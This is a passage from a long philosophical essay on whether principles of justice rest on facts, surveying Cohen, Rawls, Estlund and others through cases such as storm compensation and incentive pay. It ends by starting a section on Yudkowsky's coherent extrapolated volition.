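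This reply avoids the difficult step from agnosticism to equality, because de Maagt doesn't try to derive respect for persons from a rule about theorizing. It also brings him close to Cohen, who suspected that the fact-free principles behind Rawls's theory were hidden in its conception of people as free and equal. They still disagree about whether principles that depend partly on facts can be fundamental principles of justice. De Maagt thinks they can, if no other principle of justice lies behind them. Cohen would say that a principle of respect strong enough to generate principles of justice is already an account of what justice is.

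Political realists, who think political philosophy should start from the distinctive features of politics, object on different grounds. Edward Hall, in *Political realism and fact-sensitivity*, argues that the political principles we are prepared to endorse depend on factual judgements about how they apply to politics. He criticizes Cohen's *Why Not Socialism?* for starting from a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and work. According to Dumitru, Hall thinks a large society lacks the unity of purpose that makes such sharing possible. Rossi, who is more moderate, believes informative fact-insensitive principles exist but cannot determine how to judge particular political situations. He also warns that a philosopher who avoids facts so as not to favour the status quo may favour it even more by relying on intuitions.

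The realists' complaints are compatible with Cohen's thesis, since he never claimed that fact-free principles are enough to guide policy. Dumitru himself objects that Cohen conflates fact-sensitivity with fact-dependency. He explains the difference using Ronald Dworkin's contrast between parameters and limits. A parameter helps define a task, while a limit makes it harder to do well. For example, having fourteen lines is a parameter of writing a sonnet, and a poor vocabulary is a limit on the poet. Dumitru argues that Rawls treats stability and the need for incentives as parameters when he asks what a just society would be like. Dumitru thinks stability becomes a limit in Rawls's later book on international justice, where Rawls weakens his principles to accommodate societies that are decent but not fully just. Principles are fact-dependent, in Dumitru's sense, when theorists rely so heavily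 on facts that they make concessions to unjust practices.

Distinguishing parameters from limits is a useful way to ask which facts a theory of justice should accommodate, but it doesn't answer Cohen's thesis, which concerns every principle that has facts among its grounds, whether or not those facts are parameters. Dumitru counts the need to give people incentives as a parameter. Cohen thought that when talented people insist on higher pay, accommodating them in a theory of justice is already a concession to injustice. Both could agree about how talented people behave, so they would need something other than the facts to decide whether this behaviour is a parameter or a limit.

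## Whether cost, incentives and stability help to define justice, 1991 to 2016

Cohen objected to Rawls's treatment of incentives more than a decade before he published his thesis about facts and principles. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen (1991) examined a common defence of a British tax cut. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, had lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut said that talented people produce more when they keep more of their earnings, and that the worst off benefit, perhaps because there are more jobs or tax revenue to redistribute. They concluded that anyone who accepts inequalities that help the worst off should want the rate to stay at 40 per cent.

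Cohen did not dispute the economics, and he accepted the difference principle in a generous form that allows any inequality that does not harm the worst off. He asked why the economic claim was true. If talented people produce less when the tax rate is 60 per cent, that is because they choose to, since they could work just as hard at the higher rate. The inequality therefore helps the badly off only given a constraint that the well off, as he put it, "could remove".

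It matters who makes the argument for incentives. An economist who tells a health minister that surgeons will work fewer hours unless they earn more is making a prediction. A surgeon who tells his patients the same thing is announcing his own decision, and they can ask him to defend it. He cannot do so by appealing to the difference principle, because someone wholeheartedly committed to that principle would not need the extra money to work those hours. Cohen concluded that talented people who insist on incentives place themselves outside the community that upholds the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought many of these payments were like ransoms, since they reward people for doing what they should have done anyway.

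The surgeon might reply that he does not control how surgeons in general respond to pay. *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a blog post on Cohen's later book, suggests that in a society of many millions it does not seem obviously wrong for one person to treat findings about incentives as external facts, and that it may be too much to ask him to give up what all his colleagues receive. The post also suggests that Cohen would say this takes the colleagues' attitudes as given, which a theory of an ideally just society need not do. That answer seems right about an ideal society, but the surgeon still has a fair excuse in the actual one.

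Cohen had no objection to extra pay for particularly unpleasant jobs, or to incentives that help people escape a poverty trap, because such incentives need not create inequality. But he extended his argument beyond pay to cases such as a public hospital that sells better care to rich patients and spends some of the money on improving care for everyone. Poor patients gain from this, but only because other people are already much richer, and nobody has shown that this earlier inequality helps the poor. Cohen thought that the further back we trace the causes of our limited options, the more often we find that human choices closed off the alternatives.

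### Rules of regulation

Many of Rawls's defenders answered that the difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to personal decisions about work. The philosopher Andrew Williams gave a version of this answer, arguing that nobody could check whether others were working in an egalitarian spirit, so a principle requiring it could not serve as a shared public standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry recounts that Cohen recognized here the constructivist assumption that principles of justice have a social role to play. This led him to attack constructivism itself.

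Cohen's 2008 book distinguishes principles of justice, which in his view nobody chooses, from rules of regulation, which a government or a society adopts for their expected effects. Mandle quotes Cohen's description of such a rule, borrowed from Robert Nozick, as "a device for having certain effects". For example, officials who set a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour have weighed deaths against travel time and considered what the police can enforce. To weigh these effects, they need principles that are not themselves devices, such as one about the importance of saving lives.

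Cohen argued that the parties in the original position reason like these officials. They compare principles by how well the people they represent would do under each one, so they consider cost and whether people will keep to the rules. Cohen thought these considerations were good reasons for adopting a rule but no part of justice, so he objected to Rawls calling the principles they choose justice. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, reports that Cohen even allowed that the original position, or something like it, might be the right way to choose rules of regulation.

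This charge does not depend on the argument about chains of principles. A principle that gives weight to expense may rest on no facts, and Cohen would still deny that it is purely a principle of justice.

The distinction would also let him call it sensible for a government to pay talented people more, while denying that it was just. According to *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (2009), Cohen thought Rawls should have taken this position, holding that morally arbitrary factors ought not to determine people's shares and conceding with regret that human imperfections make it prudent to adopt less just rules.

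Johannsen argues that this later view undercuts the earlier one. In 1991, Cohen had accused talented followers of Rawls of inconsistency because they affirmed the difference principle but ignored it when they bargained over pay. If the principle is only a rule for institutions, they can support it as they support a tax law and still ask for a raise. But Johannsen also argues that an ultimate principle of justice does apply to personal choices. So Cohen could still criticize the surgeon, but he would have to appeal to equality rather than to Rawls's own principle.

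### Who pays for storm damage

Cohen's most detailed case is about compensating homeowners for storm damage. In the simplified version that Estlund discusses, a community can choose among three schemes. Full compensation pays for every repair, but some owners will then take less care of their houses, which is unfair to neighbours who protected theirs at their own expense. A deductible makes each owner who claims pay the first 200 dollars, so that carelessness costs her something. A tailored scheme investigates how careful each owner was and adjusts her compensation to match, but this is very expensive.

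An invented example shows why the deductible only partly works. Storm shutters cost 50 dollars a year and prevent all damage. Without them, a house has a one-in-ten chance each year of suffering 3,000 dollars' worth of damage, an average of 300 dollars a year. Under full compensation, an owner who thinks only of money has no reason to buy shutters. Under a 200-dollar deductible, going without them costs her an average of 20 dollars a year, which is still less than 50. She would buy them only if her chance of damage were above one in four. The tailored scheme would give her a reason to buy them even at a one-in-ten chance, by refusing to pay for damage that shutters would have prevented. But if the inspections cost 400 dollars a house each year, they would cost more than the average damage they could prevent.

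Cohen held that the tailored scheme is the most just. But if it is expensive enough, the parties in the original position will choose the deductible, because the money saved could benefit their clients in other ways. In his view, constructivists must therefore present a reasonable compromise as justice. He did not need to assume that careless owners behave badly. Estlund notes that Cohen replaced the usual term "moral hazard", which suggests some wrongdoing, with "differential care". An owner who calculates the costs and decides against shutters may not mean to exploit anyone, but the scheme is still unfair to her neighbours.

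Estlund objects that Cohen was wrong to say that Rawls identifies justice with the best rules of regulation. Rawls's parties assume full compliance, so the principles they choose might work badly as rules in a real society where some people cheat. Estlund admits that Cohen's main point still holds, since the parties choose by comparing effects, if only for an imaginary society. The correction also does little to change the storm case. Nothing in the first two schemes requires anyone to buy shutters, so a town where everyone complied could still have careless owners.

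Estlund's other objection is stronger, and concerns why the tailored scheme is more just. The reason may be that unequal outcomes are just only when they reflect things for which people are responsible. But that is Cohen's own luck egalitarianism, and he cannot assume it in an argument against a method that might lead to a different view. To avoid this, Cohen has to limit himself to claiming that total expense is not an ingredient of justice, whatever the right theory of justice turns out to be. Estlund asks how we are supposed to know that.

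Cohen answered that distributive justice is at least partly comparative, meaning that it concerns how much some people have relative to others. Total expense is not comparative, so a theory that gives weight to it must depart from justice in at least one way. Estlund compares this to arguing that pumpkin pie falls short of being pie because pie has a crust and pumpkin does not. A theory can consider both how people's shares compare and what an arrangement costs. Cohen needed to show that justice is something to balance against efficiency, rather than the right balance between efficiency and how people's shares compare, and Estlund thinks he did not show this.

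Estlund is right that the case proves less than Cohen thought, but the careful owner's complaint gives Cohen some support even without a full theory of justice. Under the deductible, she pays for her own shutters and for part of her neighbour's roof. The town can tell her that inspections would cost too much, which explains why it will not act on her complaint but does not show that she has none. A follower of Rawls can reply that her complaint is one of several considerations that determine what is just, and that the others outweigh it here. The two sides would then agree on the policy and on what she pays under it, but disagree about whether "just" describes one consideration or the final verdict.

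A review of Cohen's *Rescuing Justice and Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes his view that efficiency may sometimes override justice, but that we should then recognize that we have sacrificed something. In the discussion below Mandle's essay, Bertram made a similar point on Cohen's behalf, that if we accept a little less fairness in return for a lot more stability, we should not describe the result as perfectly fair.

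### Tax bands

Taxes that rise in steps raise the same issue. Under a banded property tax, the owner of a house worth 200,000 pounds might owe 1,500 pounds a year, while the owner of a house worth one pound more owes 1,800, the same as someone whose house is worth 250,000. Cohen argued that a finely graded tax would be fairer, but that the parties in the original position would not insist on it if it were vastly more expensive to run.

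Estlund replies that the original position mostly does not deal with tax rates. For Rawls, a tax is just if it comes from a just basic structure whose legislators are trying to satisfy the principles of justice. Cohen could respond that Rawls then has no objection in principle to taxing the poor at a higher rate than the rich, if that were the most sensible policy. Rawls could say that such a tax is not remotely likely to belong to a structure that satisfies his principles. Estlund concedes that this will not satisfy people who think some tax rates are unfair in themselves.

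A commenter on Mandle's essay, dsquared, doubted that the bands are unfair. A tax on beards would need an arbitrary line between bearded and clean-shaven men, but the line would not be what made the tax unjust. This seems a fair reply, and it makes the tax case weaker than the storm case. In the storm case, the careful homeowner paid for her shutters and then had to help someone who had not bought any, while in the tax case, the man's slightly more valuable house just falls above a cutoff that had to be set somewhere.

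### Publicity and stability

The remaining cases concern whether people can see that others follow a principle and whether they will keep following it. On Williams's account, a principle satisfies publicity only if everyone knows that it applies, can tell what it requires in particular cases and can find out how far others comply. Cohen's egalitarian spirit would probably fail this test. If a surgeon works a short week, his patients may not know whether he is caring for his mother or holding out for more money. For Rawls, a principle's stability depends on whether people who grow up under it will come to accept it and normally act on it.

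Cohen pointed out that we can intelligibly call an arrangement just but unstable, or say that a principle expresses what justice is even though nobody could check who follows it. These remarks would be contradictions if stability and publicity were part of the idea of justice. Mason (2012), in *What Is the Point of Justice?*, finds this argument powerful but thinks it leaves open the possibility that one principle of justice is better than another because it takes account of publicity and stability.

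Mason thinks this is plausible if publicity and stability count only because they help justice last. People are more willing to follow a principle when they can see others following it, because they know that nobody is exploiting them. A rough principle that everyone can check may therefore lead to more justice over time than a precise one that nobody can check. But if a principle also gives weight to the other benefits of publicity and stability, he thinks it may confuse justice with different values. He suspects that Rawls sometimes made this mistake, for example in writing that one conception of justice is preferable to another if its broader consequences are more desirable.

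Mason's claim that the rough principle leads to more justice than the precise one depends on some way to tell how much justice each produces, which the rough principle cannot provide. Cohen would say that whatever we use for this comparison is the real principle of justice, and that the rough principle is a rule of regulation. Mason can resist this only if a principle's usefulness is part of what makes it a good principle of justice.

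### What principles of justice are for

Mason takes Rawls to have believed this. Like Mandle, he traces the dispute to a disagreement about purpose, in his case the purpose of principles of justice. He counts a principle as well suited to governing a society if people can use it to design institutions, or to find rules for them, without much information that is very hard to obtain. "Compensate owners according to their care" does badly by this standard, but Cohen did not think that principles of justice had to meet it. Mason therefore argues that Rawls and Cohen would still have reached different principles even if Rawls had given up constructivism and accepted that no ultimate principle rests directly on facts.

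Rawls also required that some set of institutions be able to realize a principle of justice under the best conditions we can foresee. Cohen tested principles that fail this requirement by asking whether it would be unjust not to follow them if we could. If so, he thought, the principle is more ultimate than the feasible one we settled for.

Mason's counterexample is the principle that everyone's needs should be met, so that each person can lead a decent life. Justice may require this when there is enough for everyone, but in a shortage it may instead require helping the neediest first, or bringing as many people as possible up to a decent life. Neither of these principles follows from the first one plus the fact of shortage. Someone could look for a deeper principle that covers both situations, but Mason thinks a clear-headed person might reasonably deny that there is one. Imagining a constraint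 away may therefore lead us to a principle for different circumstances rather than a deeper principle for our own.

Mason's point works well for the needs principle but less well for the storm case. The needs principle does not settle whom to help first in a shortage, so another principle is needed there. In the storm case, the careful owner has the same complaint whether inspections cost 400 dollars or nothing, and the price affects only whether the town should act on it, so Cohen's test does seem to uncover a principle that was already there.

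Mason treats excessive demands the way he treats feasibility. If a principle left people no time or energy for projects of their own, it might be a principle for a different kind of being rather than a deeper principle for us. Cohen also let people give some priority to their own lives, but he usually described this as permission to depart from justice, whereas Mason prefers to say that justice does not demand so much. A surgeon who turns down extra shifts to spend time with his children would act unjustly but permissibly on Cohen's description, and justly on Mason's.

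Mandle asks what justice is about if it has no purpose. Cohen had imagined people who share manna from heaven equally, until an extra piece falls on Jane's land. She cannot move it but can destroy it, and does so because she thinks it unfair to have more than the others. Cohen did not think that people should always give up such gains, but he called Jane a remarkably just person. Mandle changes the story so that everyone lives in complete isolation and Jane simply knows that she has received more. He says that destroying the manna would then be foolish, and that justice gives her no reason to do it. Bertram answered that Cohen would deny that justice is for anything at all.

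The Stanford Encyclopedia entry develops, on behalf of constructivists, the suggestion that Rawls and Cohen may have used the word "justice" for two different things. For Rawls, the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and only what institutions do about it can be just or unjust. For Cohen, a state of affairs can be unjust even if nobody has acted unjustly. Using separate words would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Cohen thinks a society gives up something valuable when it pays its talented members more to get them to work. Rawls thinks the worst off have no complaint of injustice if the inequality satisfies his principles.

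### When people who reflect know the prices

Whichever of them is right about the word "justice", the distinction matters for idealized reflection. Suppose the townspeople think carefully about the three storm schemes, knowing that inspections cost 400 dollars a house. They will probably recommend the deductible, and the town would do well to follow their advice. But their recommendation doesn't show that they see nothing unfair in making careful owners pay for careless ones. It depends on both their values and the prices they were given, and nobody can separate the two from the recommendation alone.

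The mistake would begin to matter if cheap sensors cut the price of an inspection to, say, 5 dollars, because the deductible might then no longer be the best rule. A town that had recorded only the recommendation would have no reason to reconsider it, which is the danger Johannsen saw in keeping rules without the principles behind them.

One remedy is to ask the townspeople which scheme they would choose if all three cost the same. Their answer would show whether they object to the unfairness itself. But Mason's example of needs is a reason not to rely on that question alone, because people who imagine having enough for everyone don't work out whom to help first when there is too little. The townspeople would have to consider the choice at several different prices and give their reasons each time.

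Incentives complicate this further because the cost of equal pay depends on how hard talented people will work for it, and some of those reflecting may be talented themselves. The price of an inspection does not depend on whether the townspeople think carelessness is fair. If those reflecting treat the cost of equal pay as fixed too, they overlook that it depends partly on their own decision.

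## Whether human psychology limits what principles can require, from 2008

Talented people who say they won't work hard for equal pay might add that they can't help it. If true, this would seem to matter to justice, because most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". For example, a lifeguard with one boat has no duty to reach two swimmers at the same moment if they are drowning a mile apart. Facts about what people can do therefore appear to limit what any principle can require, including Cohen's ultimate principles.

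Cohen first answered, in his 2008 book, that a fact can rule out a principle without supporting any other, so his thesis about what supports principles still holds. Rossi notes that Cohen himself admits this makes the thesis less interesting. If facts can rule out principles, a theorist still has to study psychology before she can say what justice is.

Cohen therefore went further and considered someone who gives up the principle that the lifeguard must reach both swimmers only because nobody could follow it. She would accept the principle if the lifeguard had help, so she still believes that he ought to reach both swimmers if he can. That conditional principle holds however many boats there are. On this view, "ought implies can" limits the rules of regulation that particular people have to follow, but not the content of justice. The argument applies only to people whose sole objection is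 impossibility, because someone who also thinks the duty would be too demanding can reject the conditional principle too.

Rossi points out that this position protects luck egalitarianism, Cohen's own view of justice, from the objection that it can't be put into practice. A government can rarely tell how much of a person's poverty comes from bad luck and how much from her choices. If Cohen is right, this makes it harder for officials to write the rules but doesn't count against the principle.

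### Principles that presuppose facts

In "Political Philosophy for Earthlings" (2008), David Miller tried to show that facts do more than rule out principles. According to *Facts principles and global justice* (Go 2023), Miller agreed with Cohen that facts cannot entail moral principles, but thought they could still ground them, either as evidence or as presuppositions. A principle presupposes a fact if it could not be true unless the fact obtained. Miller's example is the principle that we should respect people's will, which presupposes that some beings are capable of self-conscious willing, as none would be on a planet with nothing but moss.

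Cohen replied as he had about possibility in general. He argued that the opposite principle, that we should frustrate people's will, also presupposes that people have wills, so this fact is not even part of the reason for either principle.

Rossi doubts that last claim. We can't work out from the existence of wills alone whether to respect or frustrate them, but we also can't apply the principle of respect until we know which things have wills. We need both, so the fact that wills exist may be a partial ground for each of two incompatible principles. A courtroom example supports him. Before a witness speaks, her honesty favours neither guilt nor innocence. If she testifies that the defendant was elsewhere, her honesty is part of the reason to believe he is innocent. It would have been part of the reason to believe him guilty if she had said she saw him do it.

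Cohen could accept the example and keep his thesis. Rossi's argument works best for particular acts. The fact that a patient has a will is surely part of why her doctor ought to ask for her consent. But Cohen's thesis is about principles, and he could restate Miller's principle as the conditional that if a being has a will, we should respect it. This conditional applies to nothing on the planet of moss, but it is not obviously false there. Miller's argument therefore depends on whether a principle can be true when it applies to nothing.

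Kofman argues that anyone who defends a substantial ultimate principle has to show how it responds to human needs, goals and capacities. Cohen could agree that the defence needs such facts and still deny that the principle rests on them.

### Unable and unwilling

People who say that socialism is against human nature usually mean that people are too selfish for it, not that it is impossible in the way that reaching both swimmers is. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, calls their assumption the human nature constraint. Under this constraint, a political theory is false if it requires things people will never do because of the limits of human motivation. Socialists often reply that people are less selfish than their critics think. Estlund grants for the sake of argument that people are as selfish as the critics say, but denies that this refutes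 the theory.

Estlund also grants that "ought" implies "can". He holds that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Nobody has the ability to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, even though it is possible, because most attempts fail however hard one tries. Estlund could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he is not going to. He gives this example in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), a summary of his book *Utopophobia*, to show that people who won't do something may still be able to do it.

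People who cannot bring themselves to act are a harder case. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill can't bring himself to take it to the dump because he is very selfish, not because he has an illness or phobia, though he wishes he had more willpower. If being unable to will an act made someone unable to do it, "ought implies can" would release Bill from any duty to stop. Estlund thinks that result would be silly, so he concludes that Bill can take his rubbish to the dump, even though he can't bring himself to.

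Suppose other people line up behind Bill to ask about their own rubbish. Nina and Kim are as selfish as he is, give the same reason, and should get the same answer. Even if everyone in the world joined the line, no one's case would be stronger. So Estlund argues that even if selfishness is part of human nature, it does not refute theories of justice that require people to be less selfish.

*How Do You Like Your Justice, Bent or Unbent?* (Moen 2022) reports an objection by the philosopher David Wiens. If Bill really can't bring himself to clear up, Wiens argues, then Estlund must say that justice does not demand it, because Estlund accepts that "ought implies can". Estlund can answer that Bill would succeed if he tried and did not give up. But the same is true of many people with addictions, phobias or compulsions. An addict, for example, might stay sober if he tried and never gave up. Estlund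 sets these cases aside and allows that some of these conditions may cancel a duty. If they do, his account of ability does not fully explain who has a duty, and he needs some other difference between Bill and the addict. It may be that Bill's only obstacle is how little he cares about his neighbours.

*The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) argues that Estlund's objection to the human nature constraint fails but gives him the resources for a different one. A defender of the constraint could say that the line behind Bill tests only whether numbers matter. She may care instead about the source of an inability, and think that a limit that comes from being human differs from a fault that billions of people happen to share. Estlund's remarks about cruelty are a better answer to her. If human beings were cruel by nature, hardly anyone would infer that they had no duty to be less cruel.

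Estlund applies the same reasoning to parents. In Plato's *Republic*, justice requires some parents to hand over their infants for the community to raise, and many parents could never bring themselves to do so. Estlund says they may be right to refuse, but if so, it is because their attachment to their children is morally reasonable, and it would be just as reasonable if few parents felt it.

A motive can also excuse someone for an act without making the act right. Estlund imagines a woman who could save several lives by crossing a glass walkway four thousand feet above the river in the Grand Canyon, but is too frightened. We would blame her less than if she had not bothered, but she still ought to have crossed. Her fear excuses her only if she cared properly about the people in danger. If she would have crossed to save a cat, or only to save people of her own race, we would think differently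 about her. Estlund contrasts her with a doctor who can't bring himself to work four extra hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but would gladly do it for slightly more pay than others get. It is far from clear that this doctor has any excuse.

### What to build and what would be just

A government that ignored human selfishness could do a lot of damage. Estlund illustrates this with an economic scheme devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens. People earn money in ordinary markets, the state redistributes it so that everyone ends up with the same income, and everyone has a duty to earn as much as possible before tax. In the earlier example of two groups, the talented would have to work as hard for 16 as for 20. If they won't, setting up the scheme would leave everyone poorer. Estlund agrees that a government should not set it up in that case. But a theory of justice that includes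 the scheme requires only that society both set it up and comply with it.

This distinction depends on a point about the logic of "ought", which Estlund takes from an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But he will never write it, so perhaps he ought not to accept. These claims are consistent if "he ought to do A and B" does not entail "he ought to do A". Values often work like this. Having steak and steak sauce is good, but the sauce may be no good without the steak.

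In Estlund's terms, the professor's duty to decline is a concessive requirement, because it arises only if he fails to do what he ought to, which is to accept and write. Estlund thinks full social justice includes no such concessions. It consists of the institutions a society ought to have together with morally right conduct by everyone in it.

But then it is unclear who has the duty to bring about justice. In another of Estlund's examples, a patient will die without surgery, which requires one doctor to cut and another to stitch. If one cuts and nobody stitches, the death will be agonizing. The doctors, Slice and Patch, each intend to play golf whatever the other does. Slice ought not to cut, because Patch won't stitch, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Still, many people feel that they have wronged the patient. Estlund suggests that morality can require a combination of acts by several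 people without giving any one of them a duty to act.

Anyone who thinks every wrong needs a wrongdoer will find this hard to accept. But it helps us assess the claim of the surgeon who says he can't be expected to give up his high pay while all his colleagues keep theirs. On Estlund's view, he could be right about his own duty even though the pay of surgeons as a whole is unjust.

### Bad facts

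Estlund's complaint about Rawls is narrower than Cohen's. He objects to adjusting justice to fit facts that are themselves moral failings. He is not troubled by the idea that some facts shape justice, and he takes no position on whether ultimate principles rest on facts.

Estlund asks us to suppose that talented people naturally resent anyone less talented who is as well off as they are, and that this resentment would undermine any institutions that treated the two groups alike. Because of the strains of commitment, Rawls's parties are not allowed to agree to principles that they know people will be unable to keep, so they would have reason to choose principles that give more to people with more talent. Running such a society that way might be sensible, but Rawls's theory implies that the result would be perfectly just, which Estlund finds implausible.

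In his later essay on the original position, Estlund considers two replies on Rawls's behalf. The first is that bad facts could have influenced the parties but don't. Estlund expects Cohen would have rejected this, just as he was unmoved by utilitarians who said slavery would never in fact maximize happiness. The second is that the parties assume full compliance with the principles of justice. This removes all vices that lead people to act unjustly, and it may do no harm if other vices influence the choice.

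Estlund leaves open whether this second reply works, but it doesn't seem to help with the resentful talented people. The parties may assume compliance only with principles that people can keep, and resentment makes people unable to keep the more equal ones. The vice has therefore already affected which principles are available before the parties assume that everyone will comply.

Estlund does not count every kind of self-interest as a bad fact. He accepts that people need principles of justice partly because their altruism is limited. Even those who worked hard under Carens's scheme could want more for themselves. But his argument depends on a distinction between facts that taint justice and facts that may shape it, and he does not say in general how to tell them apart.

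One contributor to a symposium on *Utopophobia* in *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, published online in 2022, thinks that Estlund misses the point of Cohen's thesis. On this reading, Cohen was giving theorists a way to find out where a concession comes from, by asking which principle makes a fact significant. He was not telling them to remove facts on the grounds that facts always make a theory concede too much. If the resentment of talented people matters because institutions should not collapse, for example, the principle is reasonable, though Cohen would say that it is not about justice. If it matters because talented people deserve to be better off than others, the principle only restates what they feel. This seems a useful way to identify bad facts, and Estlund could adopt it without accepting that ultimate principles rest on no facts.

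Moen suspects that the dispute between Estlund and Rawls is mostly verbal. Rawls wanted principles of justice to serve as a realistic long-term target, which they can't do unless people could come to comply with them. Estlund doesn't expect principles to play this role, so he and Rawls might recommend the same institutions and disagree only about whether to call them just. Moen argues that a critic of Rawls should instead show that principles of justice can't serve as a target. He gives two reasons to doubt that they can. The first is that nobody has a causal theory of how a large, complex society could reach such a distant goal. The second is that what is realistic changes as societies change, so theorists would have to keep moving the target.

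This diagnosis is more convincing for pay than for racism. If racist citizens would successfully resist equal civil rights whatever the state did, equal rights would be an unrealistic target. Moen suggests that a Rawlsian could reply that the theory is meant for liberal democracies, where such attitudes are presumably not widespread. But he notes that the theory would then not cover just institutions for other societies. The people whom the racists exclude would want to know whether they are suffering an injustice, which doesn't seem to be a question about the meaning of a word.

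### What realists say

In his realist objection, Edward Hall allows that facts may make no difference to whether a principle is true, but he thinks they limit which principles it makes sense to affirm. Few people would care about a true principle that could never apply to any actual agent. Rossi explains that affirming a principle may mean arguing that it is true or that people should act on it. Rossi adds that thinking about principles that could never apply to actual agents can still be useful. For example, imagining Hart's invulnerable creatures helps us see why we need rules against violence, though nobody would propose their morality for human beings.

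Cohen could accept some of this, since he thought political philosophy was about what we should think as well as what we should do. Estlund agrees and compares the study of justice to higher mathematics and cosmology, which people value apart from any practical use. He thinks understanding justice is part of caring about it in an informed way. Moen cites Ryan Muldoon's objection to the comparison with mathematics, which is that mathematicians, unlike political philosophers, have settled methods and definitions.

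But Cohen also described justice as an ideal that is unachievable and "nevertheless governing". Rossi doubts that Cohen's principles can govern anything. Cohen gave no method for weighing them against one another. When he argued that tax bands violate the principle that "the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens", he defended his verdict with further intuitions about imaginary cases. Rossi asks what the general principle contributes if we judge each tax system by intuition anyway. He concludes that a theory can be free of facts in Cohen's way or complete enough to guide judgements about actual politics, but not both.

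The difficulty seems to come from Cohen's pluralism more than from the absence of facts. Many utilitarians think the principle that we should maximize happiness rests on no facts, yet this principle ranks any two tax systems once we know their effects. Rossi himself says that many consequentialist theories give detailed instructions. His objection is therefore serious for Cohen, but not for everyone who accepts fact-insensitive principles.

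Rossi also argues that the limits of human imagination constrain principles, even conditional ones such as "do this if it is possible". We can affirm such a principle only if we can conceive of the act as possible. A surgeon in 1700, who had never heard of bacteria, could hardly have considered a duty to sterilize his instruments if possible. Cohen might say that the conditional principle was true even though nobody had thought of it. Rossi accepts that this is consistent, but he thinks even Cohen would be disappointed if the ultimate principles turned out to be ones people could never conceive of.

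Cohen objected to facts about motives partly because they favour the status quo. Rossi replies that intuitions can favour it too, even when nobody mentions a fact. He cites several psychological and philosophical studies to support the claim that people form their moral intuitions by taking part in existing practices. Someone who has spent her life in a market economy may find it obvious that a surgeon is entitled to ask for more money. She may then reach a conclusion about justice that suits selfish people, even if she doesn't assume that people are selfish. Rossi doesn't claim to have shown that intuitions are as biased as theories that cite facts. He says that a full comparison would need a theory of ideology, and that Cohen hasn't shown his own method to be less biased.

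### Four kinds of psychological fact

These arguments suggest dividing facts about human motives and abilities into four kinds. A hospital that needs more doctors on duty can illustrate all four.

Some facts concern what people cannot do. For example, doctors can't work for four days without sleep, however hard they try, and everyone in the debate agrees that a hospital should not ask them to. Cohen would say that this fact limits the hospital's rules but does not affect the principle that doctors ought to treat everyone who needs treatment if they can. Estlund grants that a true incapacity cancels the requirement. Rawls's parties would not agree to a principle that required the impossible. Miller holds that a principle can be grounded partly in the fact that people are able to do what it demands.

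Whether great difficulty limits what principles can require is more controversial. Suppose the only way to staff a remote clinic is for some doctors to live apart from their young children for years. Most of them could do it, in the sense that they would succeed if they tried and did not give up, but many would find it almost unbearable. Rawls can count this directly against a principle that requires them to go, because of the strains of commitment. Cohen would probably let the doctors stay at home and call this a permissible departure from justice. Estlund would ask whether their attachment to their children is reasonable. If it is, justice may not require them to leave, and if it is not, the difficulty may still excuse them. Hall could say that we have little reason to affirm a principle that almost nobody will live by.

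The hospital may also predict that doctors won't work four extra hours at their present pay. If a small rise would change their minds, they are able to do the work. Cohen and Estlund both think the hospital should consider this unwillingness when it sets salaries, but deny that it affects what justice requires. Rawls's parties do consider such facts when they choose principles, so he may regard the higher salaries as just. Rossi mentions that one could reject Rawls's use of these facts without relying on Cohen's thesis, by arguing that the right institutions would change how people respond to pay, so the parties should not treat present responses as permanent.

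Finally, some doctors may refuse to treat patients of another race. Estlund thinks this is the clearest kind of fact that must not shape justice, however common or natural the prejudice is. Cohen would exclude it too, but for the same reason he excludes any other fact. A Rawlsian can say that full compliance rules out such refusals, unless the prejudice is so strong that people could not follow a principle that forbade them. A realist would want the hospital to plan for the prejudice, and so would Estlund. He also thinks there are limits to what a state may do to cure it. In his view, imprisoning and re-educating bigots would be wrong even if it worked, but a society full of bigots would still be unjust.

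The hospital could not tell from its records which kind of fact it faced, because in every case they would show only that a doctor did not come to work. To find out whether he was able to come, it would need to know what would have happened if he had tried. To distinguish a reasonable attachment from a moral failing, it would also need a view about what he owed his patients.

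## Which facts the proposals for computed reflection take as given, 2004 to 2021

The hospital's records could not show why a doctor had stayed at home. Proposals for computed reflection assume much better data, sometimes a complete readout of a person's brain, but their designers still have to choose which features of the person count as data, what the simulated person learns and what she may change about herself. The proposals from 2004 to 2021 differ on these choices, and all of them leave some open.

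### Fred and the clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky lists several ways to describe what would be wrong with simply giving Fred box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the diamond and not a particular box, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions all favour the same act here, but in other cases they may not. For example, a patient who wants the truth from her doctor might be happier with a lie.

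CEV relies on the last description, what Fred would choose if he were different. How different he has to be depends on the question. In a second version of the case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. He would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize this later person. He calls the difficulty of explaining a conclusion to the actual Fred its "distance." Fred would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion but find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

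The clause "knew more" corrects Fred's beliefs, as when he learns where the diamond is. "Thought faster" gives him more time and ability to reason. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see a simpler way with three ropes and a teddy bear. This clause adds no new facts about the world, but it does alter the person's mind, because Yudkowsky lets it cover thinking smarter and even having more neurons.

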